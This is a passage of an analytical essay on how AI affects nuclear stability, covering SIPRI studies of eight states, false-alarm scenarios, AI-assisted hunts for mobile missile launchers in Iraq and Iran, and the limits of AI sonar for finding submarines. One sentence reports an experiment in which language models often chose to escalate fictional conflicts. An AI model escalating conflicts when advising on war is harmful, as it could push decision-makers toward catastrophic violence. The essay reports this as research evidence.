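AI can also help protect nuclear weapons. Russia has included robots and drones in the formations that accompany its mobile Yars missiles, to guard them against saboteurs. These patrols might also find some of the ground sensors an attacker had planted. But machine learning could help an attacker find flaws in a rival's missile-control software and disable the missiles before launch.

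### What the eight states were building

Official documents said little about AI in nuclear forces. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review mentioned autonomous systems only once, in connection with Russia's Poseidon torpedo. Boulanin and colleagues therefore pieced together each state's plans from budgets, speeches, technical writing and press reports.

| State | Evidence in the 2020 report | What remained unclear |
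|---|---|---|
| United States | Project Maven, which analyzed drone video; Sea Hunter, an uncrewed ship that trails submarines | How far AI would figure in the modernization of nuclear forces |
| Russia | The Perimetr command system; the Poseidon torpedo; aircraft equipment that detects submarines and ground targets | Whether a bomber that a general said "has artificial intelligence" really had it |
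| China | A hypersonic glide vehicle with reported AI guidance; a command system inspired by an American project | Whether five of the 11 systems listed used AI at all |
| India | Robots that cooperate on surveillance; research on an early-warning system | The full advice of a defense ministry task force, which the government kept secret |
| Pakistan | A presidential program for AI education, begun in December 2018 | Any official plan for military AI |
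| Britain | A 2018 defense ministry paper on combining people and machines | How AI would fit into military modernization |
| France | Published ambitions in AI | Concrete plans for the armed forces, which were only beginning to take shape |
| North Korea | Signs of interest in AI for cyberwarfare and fake videos | Almost everything else |

The lists of weapons behind this table are a poor measure of progress in machine learning. They include eight Russian systems, five of them deployed, and 13 American ones, of which only the Aegis missile defense system was deployed. Yet Boulanin and colleagues considered the United States the most advanced military user of AI. The lists make Russia look further ahead because they count older kinds of automation as AI. Perimetr, for example, dates from 1985, and the report describes it as a short series of if-then rules.

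Some entries are doubtful even under this broad definition. The list for India marks the Rustom-2 drone as using AI, but according to the text it is hard to tell whether the drone has any autonomous capability. The American evidence is better because the Pentagon publishes more. It showed that the AI in American weapons at the time followed hand-written rules. It also showed that their target recognition software could identify only large military objects of types specified in advance, which is much easier than finding a camouflaged launcher in a forest.

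### Russian and Chinese fears

Boulanin and colleagues identified four destabilizing uses of AI from the literature and the workshops: remote sensing to find submarines, conventional strikes on nuclear forces, better missile defenses, and drones or torpedoes that deliver nuclear weapons autonomously. They did not include the tracking of mobile launchers, which is central to Lieber and Press's argument. Russian and Chinese experts were especially worried about a fast, precise and stealthy conventional attack that would damage their command systems.

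This worry makes sense even for a country whose launchers are well hidden. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker has an independent 90% chance of destroying each of 100 launchers. On average, ten launchers survive, and the chance that none survive is only about one in 38,000. Suppose also that orders can reach the launcher crews by three independent routes, and the attacker has a 90% chance of cutting each one. The attacker then has a 73% chance of cutting all three, which would prevent every crew from receiving an order to fire. In the remaining 27% of cases, the whole force can retaliate.

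An attack on command is therefore much more likely to prevent all retaliation than an attack on launchers, but the result is much worse if it fails. The defender can add more routes for launch orders, or let crews fire if they lose contact with the capital. The second option is cheaper but makes an unauthorized launch more likely. An attacker could also target both command and launchers, so the experts' emphasis on command does not show that Moscow or Beijing has stopped worrying about its launchers.

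Some Russian analysts expected Russia to respond to American military AI with more nuclear weapons rather than better AI. In 2014 the Pentagon had announced its Third Offset Strategy, which relied on AI and related technology to preserve American military superiority. Vasily Kashin and Michael Raska argued in 2017 that Russia planned to respond by relying on nuclear weapons to make up for conventional weakness, as the United States had done against the larger Soviet army in the 1950s. Russia has good reason to prefer this. The head of Sberbank, its largest bank, said the country had only 6,000 to 6,500 AI researchers in 2017, while Amazon had more than 10,000 people working on its Alexa assistant.

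Topychkanov, a Russian researcher at SIPRI, thought that worsening relations with the United States might lead Russia to adopt a more offensive nuclear posture. He also found signs that Russian leaders wanted people to remain in control of nuclear weapons. These are compatible because a leader can decide to use nuclear weapons earlier in a war without handing the decision to a machine. A promise of human control is therefore a poor guide to how soon Russia would use them.

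On China, Saalman drew on Chinese technical and strategic writing as well as official statements. She found that Chinese writers focused on the weaknesses of their country's early warning and feared it would miss an incoming attack. They also discussed launch on warning and how to respond more quickly. This fits the earlier finding of Horowitz and colleagues that Chinese officials fear a missed attack more than a false alarm. That fear also gives China a reason to automate warning that is unrelated to wanting to strike first.

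Participants at the Beijing workshop discussed whether China might give up its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. Several experts thought the United States was seeking "absolute security" through better missile defenses and more accurate weapons, and that this could push states with such a pledge toward a first strike. One argued American advances had not yet affected China's pledge much. But if AI improved American forces so much that China could retaliate only with what the expert called a "third strike", too late to matter, China would have to respond. Other states might then regroup into alliances around shared technology.

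At the New York workshop, a Chinese expert thought that a deliberate American attack on China's nuclear forces was unlikely, and was more worried about escalating cyberattacks, which would let each side weaken the other without firing a weapon. This fear is believable for a country with a small arsenal and doubts about its warning system, but it is less clear how much of it comes from AI. By 2025 China was expanding its arsenal, and Chernavskikh and Palayer thought concern about increasingly autonomous American conventional weapons was probably one reason. They cite a report by the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, so the claim is an American interpretation of Chinese motives.

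### Views from India and Pakistan

India's interest in military AI is partly a response to China. General Bipin Rawat, then the head of the Indian army, said India needed to keep up with Chinese spending on it. At a United Nations meeting on autonomous weapons in 2016, India asked for controls that would not "widen the technology gap amongst states". India was behind in AI expertise, since by one estimate only 4% of its AI professionals had worked on technologies such as neural networks. Pakistan was further behind. Its president's AI program would take effect only if the government chose to carry it out, and in 2019 the Chinese company Huawei trained Pakistani instructors for it in an eight-day course.

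Software that India acquires with China in mind could also search for Pakistani launchers. Pakistan cannot easily match India's spending, so it may rely more on nuclear weapons. Boulanin and colleagues mention this possibility for India, Pakistan and North Korea. They cite the Pakistani scholar Saima Sial, among others, for the view that an insecure state may accept the risks of automated delivery.

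The workshops considered what would happen if one side mistook the other's drone for a nuclear attack. Participants did not think this likely in South Asia at the time, because India and Pakistan were only beginning to use armed drones and had shown restraint. In February 2019, after a suicide bomber killed 40 people in Indian-administered Kashmir, the two countries carried out airstrikes on each other's territory, but neither reportedly changed the alert status of its nuclear weapons.

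A Pakistani participant warned that a future crisis might go differently if both countries had armed drones and had already put their nuclear forces on alert. The participant thought Pakistan would probably be the side that escalated unintentionally, because India had stronger conventional forces and had promised not to use nuclear weapons first. This may be an honest assessment, but it also serves Pakistan's interests. Pakistan tries to deter a conventional attack by making India believe it might use nuclear weapons early, and a Pakistani expert who says so abroad reinforces that message.

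Chernavskikh and Palayer note that missiles take little time to fly between neighbors, which leaves little time for decisions and increases the pressure to retaliate quickly. They add that fallout would make a state reluctant to use nuclear weapons so close to its own territory. In 2020 Boulanin and colleagues thought India and Pakistan were less likely than larger nuclear states to have a false alarm like Petrov's outside a deep crisis, because they had not yet built early-warning systems or put nuclear weapons in permanent operational deployment. However, India was already working on an early-warning system, which could reduce fear of a surprise attack but would also introduce a kind of false alarm that the region had so far avoided.

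Indian and Pakistani participants were particularly worried about deliberate deception. A group could release fake videos of an attack or of nuclear forces going on alert, which might set off a crisis if even one government believed them. They discussed Jaish-e-Mohammed, an armed group with an interest in keeping the two countries hostile. They doubted that such a group could run a sophisticated campaign, and noted that it had simpler ways to cause trouble. Generative AI has since reduced the skill such a campaign requires, but getting a government to trust a video over its own intelligence is still difficult.

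### Could a false alarm happen again?

Experts in Stockholm and New York disagreed about whether machine learning would make another false alarm like Petrov's more dangerous. Some feared automation bias, since officers would have less reason to check warnings if the new software detected attacks better than the old. A Russian expert replied that "Petrov incidents actually happen all the time" and that states with weapons on alert had learned to require confirmation from several systems before launching.

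Confirmation helps only if the systems do not make the same mistake. Boulanin and colleagues therefore recommend using more than one kind of sensor, with different recognition software for each. That is sound advice, but different programs may still be trained on the same simulated attacks, because there are no real ones. They could then make the same mistakes even if different companies built them. Another expert wanted the people who run early warning to be separate from those who authorize a launch. At least then, a team that wrongly trusted its warning software could not authorize a launch on its own.

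In one scenario from the workshops, a crisis begins without any AI failure inside a nuclear force. An American ally without nuclear weapons loses control of a surveillance drone and does not tell Washington. Underwater sensors near Murmansk, a major Russian naval base, detect the drone as an unknown object that might be a submarine or an autonomous torpedo. Russia puts its naval and air forces on alert, the United States sees this and does the same, and each country takes the other's alert as evidence of hostile intent.

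Participants thought underwater vehicles were more dangerous in this respect than aircraft because they are harder to identify and to signal intentions with. Their best real example suggests that governments can show restraint. In December 2016 China seized an American underwater drone and returned it several days later, and relations did not suffer much. The drone had no crew, so neither government had to worry about casualties or prisoners. But both governments knew what it was, whereas the danger near Murmansk comes from not knowing what a vehicle is.

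### How far the evidence supports the conclusions

The final report's most confident conclusion is that machine learning will enter nuclear forces, and that only the manner and timing are uncertain. It reasons that nuclear states have used automation since the 1960s, and that machine learning is useful for so many tasks that someone will buy it for at least some of them. These are good reasons to expect adoption, but they do not show that it had already happened. The United States used eight-inch floppy disks to coordinate nuclear operations until 2019, and Scharre and Depp's 2026 account of the Pentagon suggests that it remains cautious about new technology in this area.

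Boulanin and colleagues also argue that AI can raise the risk of war before anyone deploys it. A state that expects a rival's AI to threaten its second-strike capability might join an AI race, build more nuclear weapons, abandon a restrained doctrine, put its forces on higher alert or automate their launch. Geist and Lohn similarly claim that belief in a tracking system can be destabilizing even if the system does not work. SIPRI's regional approach also gives some idea of which states would choose which response.

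The evidence for these responses is uneven, and it is weakest for the more dangerous ones. Governments had plainly begun to compete in AI, but none of the official strategies clearly linked AI to nuclear deterrence. Kashin and Raska's account supports the idea of a nuclear buildup, at least for Russia. Some workshop participants doubted that fear of AI alone would make a state raise its alert level, and most experts thought major powers would not automate a launch.

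Contributors to Boulanin's volume worried more about armed forces misunderstanding AI's weaknesses than about superintelligent machines. They feared that software might work well in tests but fail when conditions changed slightly, and that a government afraid of falling behind might use it anyway. By then there was plenty of evidence that machine learning could fail in this way, but much weaker evidence that a nuclear state would rush to adopt it. That evidence was mostly reasoning about rivalry and speculation about North Korea, whose programs outsiders knew little about. The floppy disks suggest instead that nuclear forces adopt new technology slowly. Premature adoption is easier to imagine in conventional forces, which can try a new drone without risking a nuclear launch.

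Boulanin and colleagues wrote that AI alone was unlikely to cause nuclear use, and that political hostility and poor communication would matter at least as much. This is almost certainly true, but it is less reassuring than it sounds, because hardly any war has a single cause. A warning system that turned one crisis in twenty into a war would be a disaster even if each of those wars also required a political quarrel.

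Their predictions about timing have held up poorly. They thought the latest advances would not become military capabilities for "many years, if not decades". Within five years, Ukraine had used drones with AI to strike a Russian early-warning radar and bases for nuclear-capable bombers, according to Chernavskikh and Palayer. The final report also said that even the most optimistic researchers expected general AI, able to match people across most tasks, to remain science fiction for the foreseeable future. Its only source for this was an article about Ray Kurzweil's prediction that the singularity, a point at which machine intelligence transforms civilization, would arrive by 2045. That prediction hardly supports the report's claim, which looks even less plausible given AI's progress since then.

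### The 2025 paper on AI outside nuclear forces

By 2025 just over half of the nine nuclear-armed states had said explicitly that people would keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Chernavskikh and Palayer argue that such statements leave much of the danger unaddressed, because a president who alone decides whether to launch still relies on intelligence sorted by software and reacts to a conventional war that software has accelerated. Their paper therefore concentrates on AI in ordinary military systems, which the 2020 report had treated as one source of risk among several.

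These systems matter partly because of entanglement between nuclear and conventional forces. Russia's Iskander launcher, for example, can fire missiles with either nuclear or conventional warheads. An attacker might use AI to locate Iskanders because they are bombarding its troops, but Russia might conclude that the attacker is hunting its nuclear weapons. Better software makes the search more effective but doesn't make its purpose clearer to Russia.

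Chernavskikh and Palayer divide decision-support software into three types. Descriptive software organizes information; in a launcher hunt, it might show that 20 launchers have left their garrisons. Predictive software estimates what will happen, such as the chance that those launchers are about to fire. Prescriptive software recommends an action, such as striking them. Even when a display recommends nothing, its wording or layout can push a leader toward escalation, as could have happened with Petrov's screen.

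They also distinguish puzzles, which more data can solve, from mysteries, such as an opponent's intentions. More data can show where a launcher is, but not whether it left its garrison to attack or to avoid being destroyed, which the crew itself may not know. The distinction is useful because success in locating a launcher can create false confidence about why it moved.

Chernavskikh and Palayer's point about mysteries does not depend on any particular model, but their case against AI advice is weaker where it depends on how the software behaves. They write that AI cannot exercise doubt or recognize the taboo against using nuclear weapons. Current language models can discuss both sensibly when asked, although nobody knows whether they would do so reliably in a real crisis. Chernavskikh and Palayer also cite a 2024 experiment by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, in which language models often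 chose to escalate fictional conflicts. Those models are now more than two years old, so the experiment is better evidence that escalation needs testing than of how today's models would behave.

The danger of bad AI advice also depends on how a state runs its nuclear forces. Russia and the United States can launch within minutes, and one leader can give the order. China and India have typically stored warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime, and China may require a collective decision, which gives people more time to notice a mistake. But the 2020 report found that China, India and Pakistan were moving away from separate storage as they put nuclear weapons on submarines, so this safeguard may be weakening as AI advice becomes more common. Chernavskikh and Palayer suggest requiring human approval at several points before any nuclear use.

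The 2025 paper has better evidence than its predecessor that autonomous conventional weapons can change nuclear policy. In November 2024, as growing numbers of Ukrainian drones flew into Russia, Moscow revised its nuclear doctrine to put more emphasis on air attacks as grounds for nuclear use and explicitly included drones. This supports the argument that conventional technology can lower the threshold for nuclear use. It does not show that fear of future AI is enough to lower it, because the drones were already in use and Russia would have objected to them whether or not AI guided them.

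Chernavskikh and Palayer expect large and varied arsenals to survive disarming strikes in the near term, because even with AI an attacker would need a great many weapons to destroy silo fields, several airbases and submarines at sea. They think smaller forces, such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea, may become more vulnerable, but they offer no model or numbers of their own to show how small a force must be to be at risk. Lieber and Press also concede that rich countries will protect their weapons more easily than poor ones. China may be moving from the vulnerable group to the safer one by building more weapons, but this brings the arms race that strategic stability is supposed to prevent.

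## Machine learning in actual hunts for mobile missiles

Forecasts of AI's effect on hidden launchers rest mostly on models and expert opinion, but armed forces have also hunted real launchers. When they did so in Iraq in 1991, they had almost no software that could recognize a launcher. By the 2026 hunt in Iran, AI was helping them choose thousands of targets. The launchers in both countries carried conventional missiles.

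### Iraq in 1991

During the Gulf War, Iraq fired Scuds, Soviet-designed short-range ballistic missiles, at Israel and Saudi Arabia from launchers that could drive away afterward. The United States and its allies flew 2,493 sorties against Scud targets, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Two*. The Gulf War Air Power Survey, which the US Air Force commissioned, found no indisputable proof that aircraft had destroyed even one mobile launcher. Commandos may have done better. One group reportedly found nine launchers under a bridge on the highway from Baghdad to Amman, where they would have been hidden from cameras overhead.

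SOF News' *Desert Storm* gives several reasons for the failed hunt for Iraq's mobile Scud launchers. The launchers' electronic signals were not distinctive enough to locate them. Crews camouflaged the launchers, often moved them at night, and drove quickly to a new hiding place after firing. Sophisticated decoys attracted aircraft. American commanders were also slow to act, turning to the mobile launchers only four days into the air campaign, after targeting Iraq's air defenses and air bases, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Three*. General Norman Schwarzkopf had called the Scuds "militarily insignificant", and senior officers later admitted that they had underestimated the political effect of even a few inaccurate missiles.

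Better recognition software might have helped with the camouflage and decoys. It would have done nothing about the late start and little about the quick departures, because hitting a launcher that leaves quickly requires weapons close by, as RAND's figures on delay imply. The crews escaped even though a launch revealed roughly where the launcher was. Kipphut concluded in a study of the effort against the Scuds that finding and destroying mobile launchers takes a great deal of time and resources. Stanley writes in a 2006 study for the Air Force that the United States spent billions of dollars after the war on precision weapons and surveillance systems.

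### American programs since 2016

Defense One's *The Increasingly Automated Hunt for Mobile Missile Launchers* (April 2016) described a $10 million intelligence project to train computers to pick out launcher-shaped objects in images from satellites, aircraft and drones. The software only had to alert analysts to possible launchers, so people could still discard false alarms.

Two years later, the Reuters article *Deep in the Pentagon, a secret AI program* (Stewart 2018) revealed that there were several such programs, all classified. Officials wanted software to help anticipate the launch of a nuclear-capable missile and track mobile launchers in North Korea and elsewhere. The Trump administration proposed $83 million for one of the programs in the next year's budget, more than triple its funding at the time. A pilot project focused on North Korea, and the military was already testing an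 early prototype for tracking launchers. Researchers used the intelligence agencies' commercial cloud service to search for patterns and anomalies in data, including data from radar that can penetrate storms and foliage.

Officials presented the work as defensive. With more warning, a president could try diplomacy, or the military would have more time to destroy a missile before its launch. But budget documents mentioned plans to extend the launcher program to the Pentagon's other main concerns, including Russia and China. If Geist and Lohn are right that a rival need only believe in a tracking system to be alarmed by it, these documents gave Moscow and Beijing good reason for alarm.

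They did not show that the software worked. Steven Walker, the director of DARPA, told Stewart that people still had to review its conclusions "because these systems can be fooled". Students at MIT had recently got an advanced Google image classifier to identify a plastic turtle as a rifle. William Roberts, who led work on AI at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), the US agency that analyzes satellite images, said that much commercial software was considered good if it was half right, whereas his agency "can't be wrong". The NGA said it had used AI to scan 12 million images in 2017, and Roberts reported progress in detecting whether a target was present. Some officials expected parts of the missile program to become viable in the early 2020s. Judging only from that schedule, the United States may have had some version of it by the time of the war with Iran.

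The evidence about the NGA is firmer. Austin Long, who wrote about Cold War tracking with Brendan Green and was later the Joint Staff's deputy director for strategic stability, contributed a short paper to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). He writes that machine learning now assists with much of the agency's first processing of satellite images, because there are far too many for people to handle alone. Much American targeting, nuclear and conventional, starts from these images, so AI is already part of nuclear targeting, although at an early stage of the process and with people checking its work. Long does not say that AI can follow a moving launcher, which is much harder than sorting images.

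Long considers this one of the less risky uses of AI. He says it has not produced risky results so far and may prevent mistakes like the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. He is thinking of the risk that the United States hits the wrong target, but a Chinese planner would worry more about accurate strikes.

### Iran's launchers in 2025 and 2026

Israel fought Iran for twelve days in June 2025, and on February 28, 2026, Israel and the United States began a much longer air campaign. In the first war, American, Israeli and Gulf Arab defenses faced more than 570 Iranian ballistic missiles, according to Kasapoglu's *Between Attrition and Adaptation*. Iran had far more missiles than launchers, so destroying a launcher reduced its fire more than destroying a missile did. *Iran's Evolving Missile and Drone Threat* (2026), from JINSA, a Washington think tank that favors close military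 ties with Israel, recommended targeting the launchers rather than the missiles.

The Israeli military said that since June 2025 it had eliminated about 200 of Iran's ballistic missile launchers and made dozens more inoperable, together roughly half the force, according to Kurdistan24's *Israeli Strikes Halve Iran's Ballistic Missile Launchers, The New York Times Reports*. On March 5, JINSA's *Iran's Missile Firepower Has Almost Run Out* (2026) identified launcher losses as the main limit on how many missiles Iran could fire each day. It forecast that Iran could lose its ability to fire at Israel within days or a week, but Israel was still facing regular barrages nearly a month later.

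The United States and Israel disagreed about how many Iranian launchers were left. Israel said in March that it had destroyed or disabled around 60% of an estimated 470, a claim repeated in QOSHE's *US intelligence said to assess around half of Iran's missile launchers*. In early April, Britzky, Bertrand and colleagues reported for CNN that American intelligence thought about half were intact, while Israeli officials thought only 20 to 25% were operational (*US intelligence assesses Iran maintains significant missile launching capability, sources say*). The gap is partly a matter of definition, because Israel left out launchers that strikes had buried or shut inside tunnels, while the American figure may have included them. If both started from 470, the Americans were counting about 235 launchers and the Israelis between 94 and 118, so well over 100 may have been trapped but not destroyed.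 The Pentagon called the CNN report "completely wrong". All these counts came from governments at war with Iran, and no neutral observer could check them.

Britzky and colleagues' sources said so many launchers survived mainly because Iran had spent decades preparing tunnels and caves to hide them in. The other reason was that crews fired and moved before anyone could hit them, as in 1991. American forces had met the same difficulty with the Houthis, Iran's allies in Yemen. The attackers increasingly bombed tunnel entrances and the bulldozers Iran used to reopen them.

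American officials preferred to cite how much Iran was firing. By March 19 its ballistic missile attacks on American forces had fallen by 90%, according to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. The loss of launchers would not explain so large a drop, by either the American or the Israeli count. Crews trapped in tunnels or afraid to come out can't fire much, and Iran may also have been saving missiles. The campaign therefore did much better at suppressing launchers than at destroying them.

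Estimates of Iran's missiles changed in a similar way. About a month into the war, American sources believed that a third of the arsenal was destroyed and another third was probably damaged, destroyed or buried (Sullivan 2026, *Has Trump achieved his goals in the war with Iran?*). In May, Small Wars Journal's *Intel Suggests Iran's Missiles Aren't Gone* (2026) described classified assessments that Iran still had about 70% of its prewar missiles, suggesting that much of the uncertain third had survived, and that it had restored 30 of its 33 missile sites along the Strait of Hormuz.

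In November, American officials estimated that Iran had 1,500 to 2,500 missiles, more than half its prewar number, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran still has thousands of missiles despite war, US intelligence says*. But the prewar number is uncertain. Sullivan puts it between 2,500 and 6,000, and if it was near 6,000, Iran had lost more than half its missiles. Jim Lamson, a former CIA analyst of Iran's military, told reporters that such estimates can be "extremely low confidence even with all the classified information".

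Iran's factories fared much worse than its launchers. In *Iran Faces Severe Challenges to Rebuild Missile and Drone Production*, Lamson (2026) counts more than 40 ballistic missile industry sites that Israel and the United States attacked between 2024 and 2026. He judges the damage severe, although Iran may still assemble hundreds or even thousands of missiles and drones from stored parts. Factories don't move, so planners can study them for years and attack again if the first bomb misses. The contrast supports the view, shared by Lieber and Press and their critics, that the main obstacle to destroying mobile launchers is finding them.

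### What AI contributed

The American military chose many of its targets in the Iran war with the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence and helps commanders plan strikes. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that, with its help, American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month. One of the first targets was Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* also credits AI with speeding up the steps from finding a target to striking it, and warns that analysts must know when to question its output.

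These figures provide little evidence about the launcher hunt. Even if the attackers had struck all 470 launchers, those would have been less than 4% of the 13,000 targets. The rest included many buildings and bases at known locations, and software can help plan strikes on those without finding anything hidden. Better image recognition also cannot reveal what is inside a tunnel, though it can help monitor the entrance.

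Critics of the campaign have mostly focused on the war as a whole rather than on the recognition software. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, argues that strategic air power failed again in Iran even with AI's help. The critics have a strong case, since in late November Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and tankers in the Strait of Hormuz. But these setbacks don't show that the software failed, and former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems had largely done what they were programmed to do.

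The attackers did claim hundreds of launchers in Iran, compared with no indisputable kills from the air in 1991. Some of that improvement is probably real, but machine learning's share of it is unknown because drones, precise weapons and intelligence from inside Iran had improved too. The claims may also be too high, since estimates of damage from the air were too high in 1991 and JINSA's March 5 forecast was far too optimistic.

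### Why nuclear forces are a different target

The campaign against Iran's launchers lasted more than a month, while a disarming strike has to succeed before the other side can react, perhaps within minutes. If the rate of loss was constant over the first five weeks, the American estimate implies that the attackers destroyed about 2% of the remaining launchers per day. The Israeli estimate, which counts buried launchers as lost, implies 4 to 5%. The real rate surely varied, but a nuclear state that lost even a quarter of its launchers on the first day could still retaliate with the rest.

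A long campaign also let the attackers learn from their misses, because an Iranian crew that fired showed roughly where it was, and aircraft could then go after it. In a nuclear war, finding a launcher after it fires would be too late to stop it from retaliating. Iran's earlier operations had also given its enemies many examples to study. FDD's Long War Journal's *Iranian ballistic missile operations* (2026) counts at least 15 missile operations against foreign targets from Iranian territory since January 2024. Software that learns the habits of launcher crews needs such examples, but nuclear forces provide only tests, exercises and routine patrols.

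American and Israeli aircraft controlled the sky over Iran, which no attacker could count on over Russia or China. Iran was also much poorer than either attacker and could do little to their satellites. If half of its launchers could survive under those conditions, at least as large a share of a great power's launchers should survive, provided they have left their garrisons.

A surviving launcher also matters more when its missiles are nuclear. A 90% fall in missile fire is a major success against conventional warheads. But if Iran's 570 missiles in 2025 had been nuclear, the remaining 10% would have been 57 nuclear missiles, and even good missile defenses might not have stopped them all.

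A nuclear attack would have some advantages over the conventional bombing of Iran. A nuclear warhead can destroy a launcher without hitting it precisely, and it could collapse tunnels that conventional bombs only blocked. An attacker trying to disarm its enemy would also concentrate on the launchers, whereas the Americans and Israelis were bombing ships, factories and leaders at the same time. Iran's tunnels offer some reassurance to North Korea, which has weak air defenses and a small nuclear arsenal, but it should not assume that tunnels would protect it from a nuclear attack.

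### Bracken and the case for survival

Paul Bracken, a political scientist and emeritus professor of management at Yale, has most persistently forecast that the hunt for mobile missiles will succeed. In 2016 he wrote for the Foreign Policy Research Institute that it was getting "faster, cheaper, and better", and in a 2020 report for the same institute he explained why. Cold War reconnaissance was "low touch": a satellite passed overhead now and then, and an agent reported rarely. In "high touch" reconnaissance, drones, hacked computers, security cameras, telephones and insiders repeatedly observe the target without being noticed. No single sensor would be enough. AI would direct the sensors, pick out the target in their data and pass its location to weapons such as hypersonic missiles. Bracken expected quick progress because much of the technology came from commercial companies rather than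 slow military laboratories.

He thought smaller nuclear powers, such as Pakistan and North Korea, faced the greatest danger and said they had been slow to notice it. A major power might be able to destroy their launchers with conventional weapons alone. He expected the smaller powers to respond by building more missiles and by using decoys and AI-generated data to mislead others about their forces.

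By September 2026 Bracken was more definite. In *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age* (2026), he writes that until recently nobody could reliably track mobile targets, but that AI combined with other technologies now makes it possible to track and destroy them. He compares this to American car insurers, which offer a discount to customers who install a phone app. The app records where and how they drive, and the insurer can learn their habits well enough to tell whether a parent or a teenager is driving.

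The analogy explains well how software can combine ordinary data into a detailed record of behavior. But the insurer's customers agree to carry the tracker, while a missile crew can leave its telephones behind. The insurer also loses little if it misjudges one driver. Bracken included Iran among the countries whose missiles the United States was learning to find, but the war there does not support his 2026 statement that the ability has arrived. The attackers had many of the tools he lists, yet according to their own intelligence, about half the launchers were intact after five weeks. His 2020 prediction that the hunt would improve has held up better. Bracken himself writes that no technological advantage lasts long, because rivals copy it or find a counter.

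Others conclude from the same record that launchers survive. The National Interest's *The First Gulf War Shows How Hard It Is* argues from the Scud hunt that it is easy to overestimate the damage to an enemy who fires and runs. It acknowledges that drones, sensors and communications have improved greatly since 1991, but concludes that North Korea's launchers, which are far more numerous than Iraq's were, could probably outlast the opening days of a war. Iran's force survived that long. In 2007, Li took a more balanced view of China's DF-31 missiles, writing that neither China nor the United States could be completely confident of the outcome. That still seems right for China, and Iran's experience gives little reason to change it.

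Specialists on North Korea differ over what Pyongyang should learn from the Iran war. 38 North's *Eight Lessons for North Korea's Nuclear and Missile Forces* (2026), written in the war's first weeks, lists road-mobile missiles among the issues North Korea needs to address. The Korea Economic Institute's *Tactical and Operational Lessons North Korea Is Learning From the Iran War* argues that the war confirmed the value of buried facilities and dispersed missiles, but warns that North Korea may become more willing to use nuclear weapons early.

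In his 2020 report for the Foreign Policy Research Institute, Bracken wrote that no country had ever sent all its mobile missiles out of their peacetime bases, and that doing so could provoke the attack it was meant to help them survive. A government might also disperse a few launchers to signal resolve, expecting its enemy to notice.

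## Whether AI could expose missile submarines

Light and radio waves fade quickly in seawater, so the satellites and drones used to find mobile launchers can detect little of a missile submarine once it has dived. Searchers mostly have to listen for it, and the sea is noisy. AI is good at interpreting sensor data, but its value under water depends on how much of the submarine's signal reaches a sensor.

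### How a submarine gives itself away

Passive sonar uses underwater microphones to pick up the sound of a submarine's machinery and propeller. The submarine's crew can't tell that anyone is listening, but a single set of microphones usually gives only the direction of the sound, not its distance. Active sonar sends out a pulse of sound and times the echo to measure the distance. But the crew can hear the pulse from much farther away than the searcher can hear the echo, so the submarine has a chance to leave.

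Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, gathers much of the public evidence on how far these and other methods reach.

| Trace | Range | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Sound, heard by microphones towed behind a ship | 1 to 6 km | Noise and seabed conditions vary |
| Sound, heard by a large array on the seabed | 5 to 63 km | The array cannot follow the submarine |
| Echo of one active sonar in the Yellow Sea | 3.5 to 5 km | The submarine hears the pulse |
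| Distortion of the earth's magnetic field | About 1 km | The signal falls with the cube of distance |
| Electric field | Tens of meters | Natural noise hides it |
| Wake, seen by radar from aircraft or satellites | Long, in the right conditions | A deep, slow submarine barely disturbs the surface |

The first two rows come from a Chinese naval study of the Miyako Strait, near Okinawa, and apply to Chinese submarines moving slowly. At high speed the same submarines might be audible up to 49 and 90 kilometers away, but there is little reason for a missile submarine to move fast on patrol. Nuclear submarines are so hard to hear that they occasionally collide, as a British and a French one did in the Atlantic in 2009.

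Some people claim that new quantum sensors could detect a submarine's magnetic field at six kilometers. The field falls with the cube of distance, so detecting it at six kilometers instead of one takes an instrument 216 times (6³) as sensitive. Such an instrument would also be easier to fool with a magnetic decoy.

Chinese scientists have proposed a satellite that would probe the upper ocean with a laser, and described it as a step toward a "transparent ocean". Stefanick doubts that it could track submarines. Clouds block the laser, and they cover 50 to nearly 80% of the sky over the Taiwan Strait. Anything else in the water about ten meters across would also look like a submarine.

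### What software can and cannot recover

A submarine's sound weakens with distance until background noise drowns it out. Near that limit, machine learning can help distinguish sounds such as the steady hum of a pump from the noise of passing ships and breaking waves. *US Navy tests AI-powered submarine hunter* (Peck, 2026) reports that the Navy tried an AI sonar system against submarines at a large Pacific exercise in the summer of 2026. Naval Today's *US Navy trials Lockheed Martin's AI-powered sub hunter* (2026) describes the system as rapidly retrainable, which helps when the noise differs from one sea to the next.

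A simplified calculation shows what such software can gain. If the intensity of sound falls with the square of distance, then

new range = old range × √(improvement in sensitivity)

Software that can recognize a sound half as strong as before therefore extends the detection range by 41%. To extend it tenfold, the software would have to recognize a sound one hundredth as strong. Shipping has been raising the noise in the Barents Sea, where Russian submarines patrol, by about ten decibels a decade. By the same formula, this tenfold increase in intensity cuts the range by two-thirds. Sound spreads less regularly in real seas than the formula assumes. East of Hainan, where China bases submarines, a small change of direction can weaken a sound by a further factor of 100 to 1,000.

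Software can also combine data over a longer time or from more microphones, but the sea scrambles the sound, so the gains eventually stop. Once the recording contains nothing that distinguishes the submarine from noise, no program can find it, and the searcher needs a closer sensor or a different kind. Making the software more sensitive only adds false alarms. A network that makes a million decisions an hour, with a false alarm rate of one in 100,000, raises 240 false alarms a day. Tracking software then links some of them into tracks of submarines that do not exist. Stefanick reports that beyond a certain density of false alarms, tracking can fail even with unlimited computing power.

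He finds that neural networks do best when engineers combine them with knowledge of ocean physics, and that published systems still perform worse as the signal weakens. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, compared AI with quantum sensors, satellites and advanced acoustics, and found that only AI processing of passive sonar offered a real, though gradual, improvement in detection. Brookings' *AI below the waterline* (2026) likewise concludes that physics keeps the seas far from transparent "for now".

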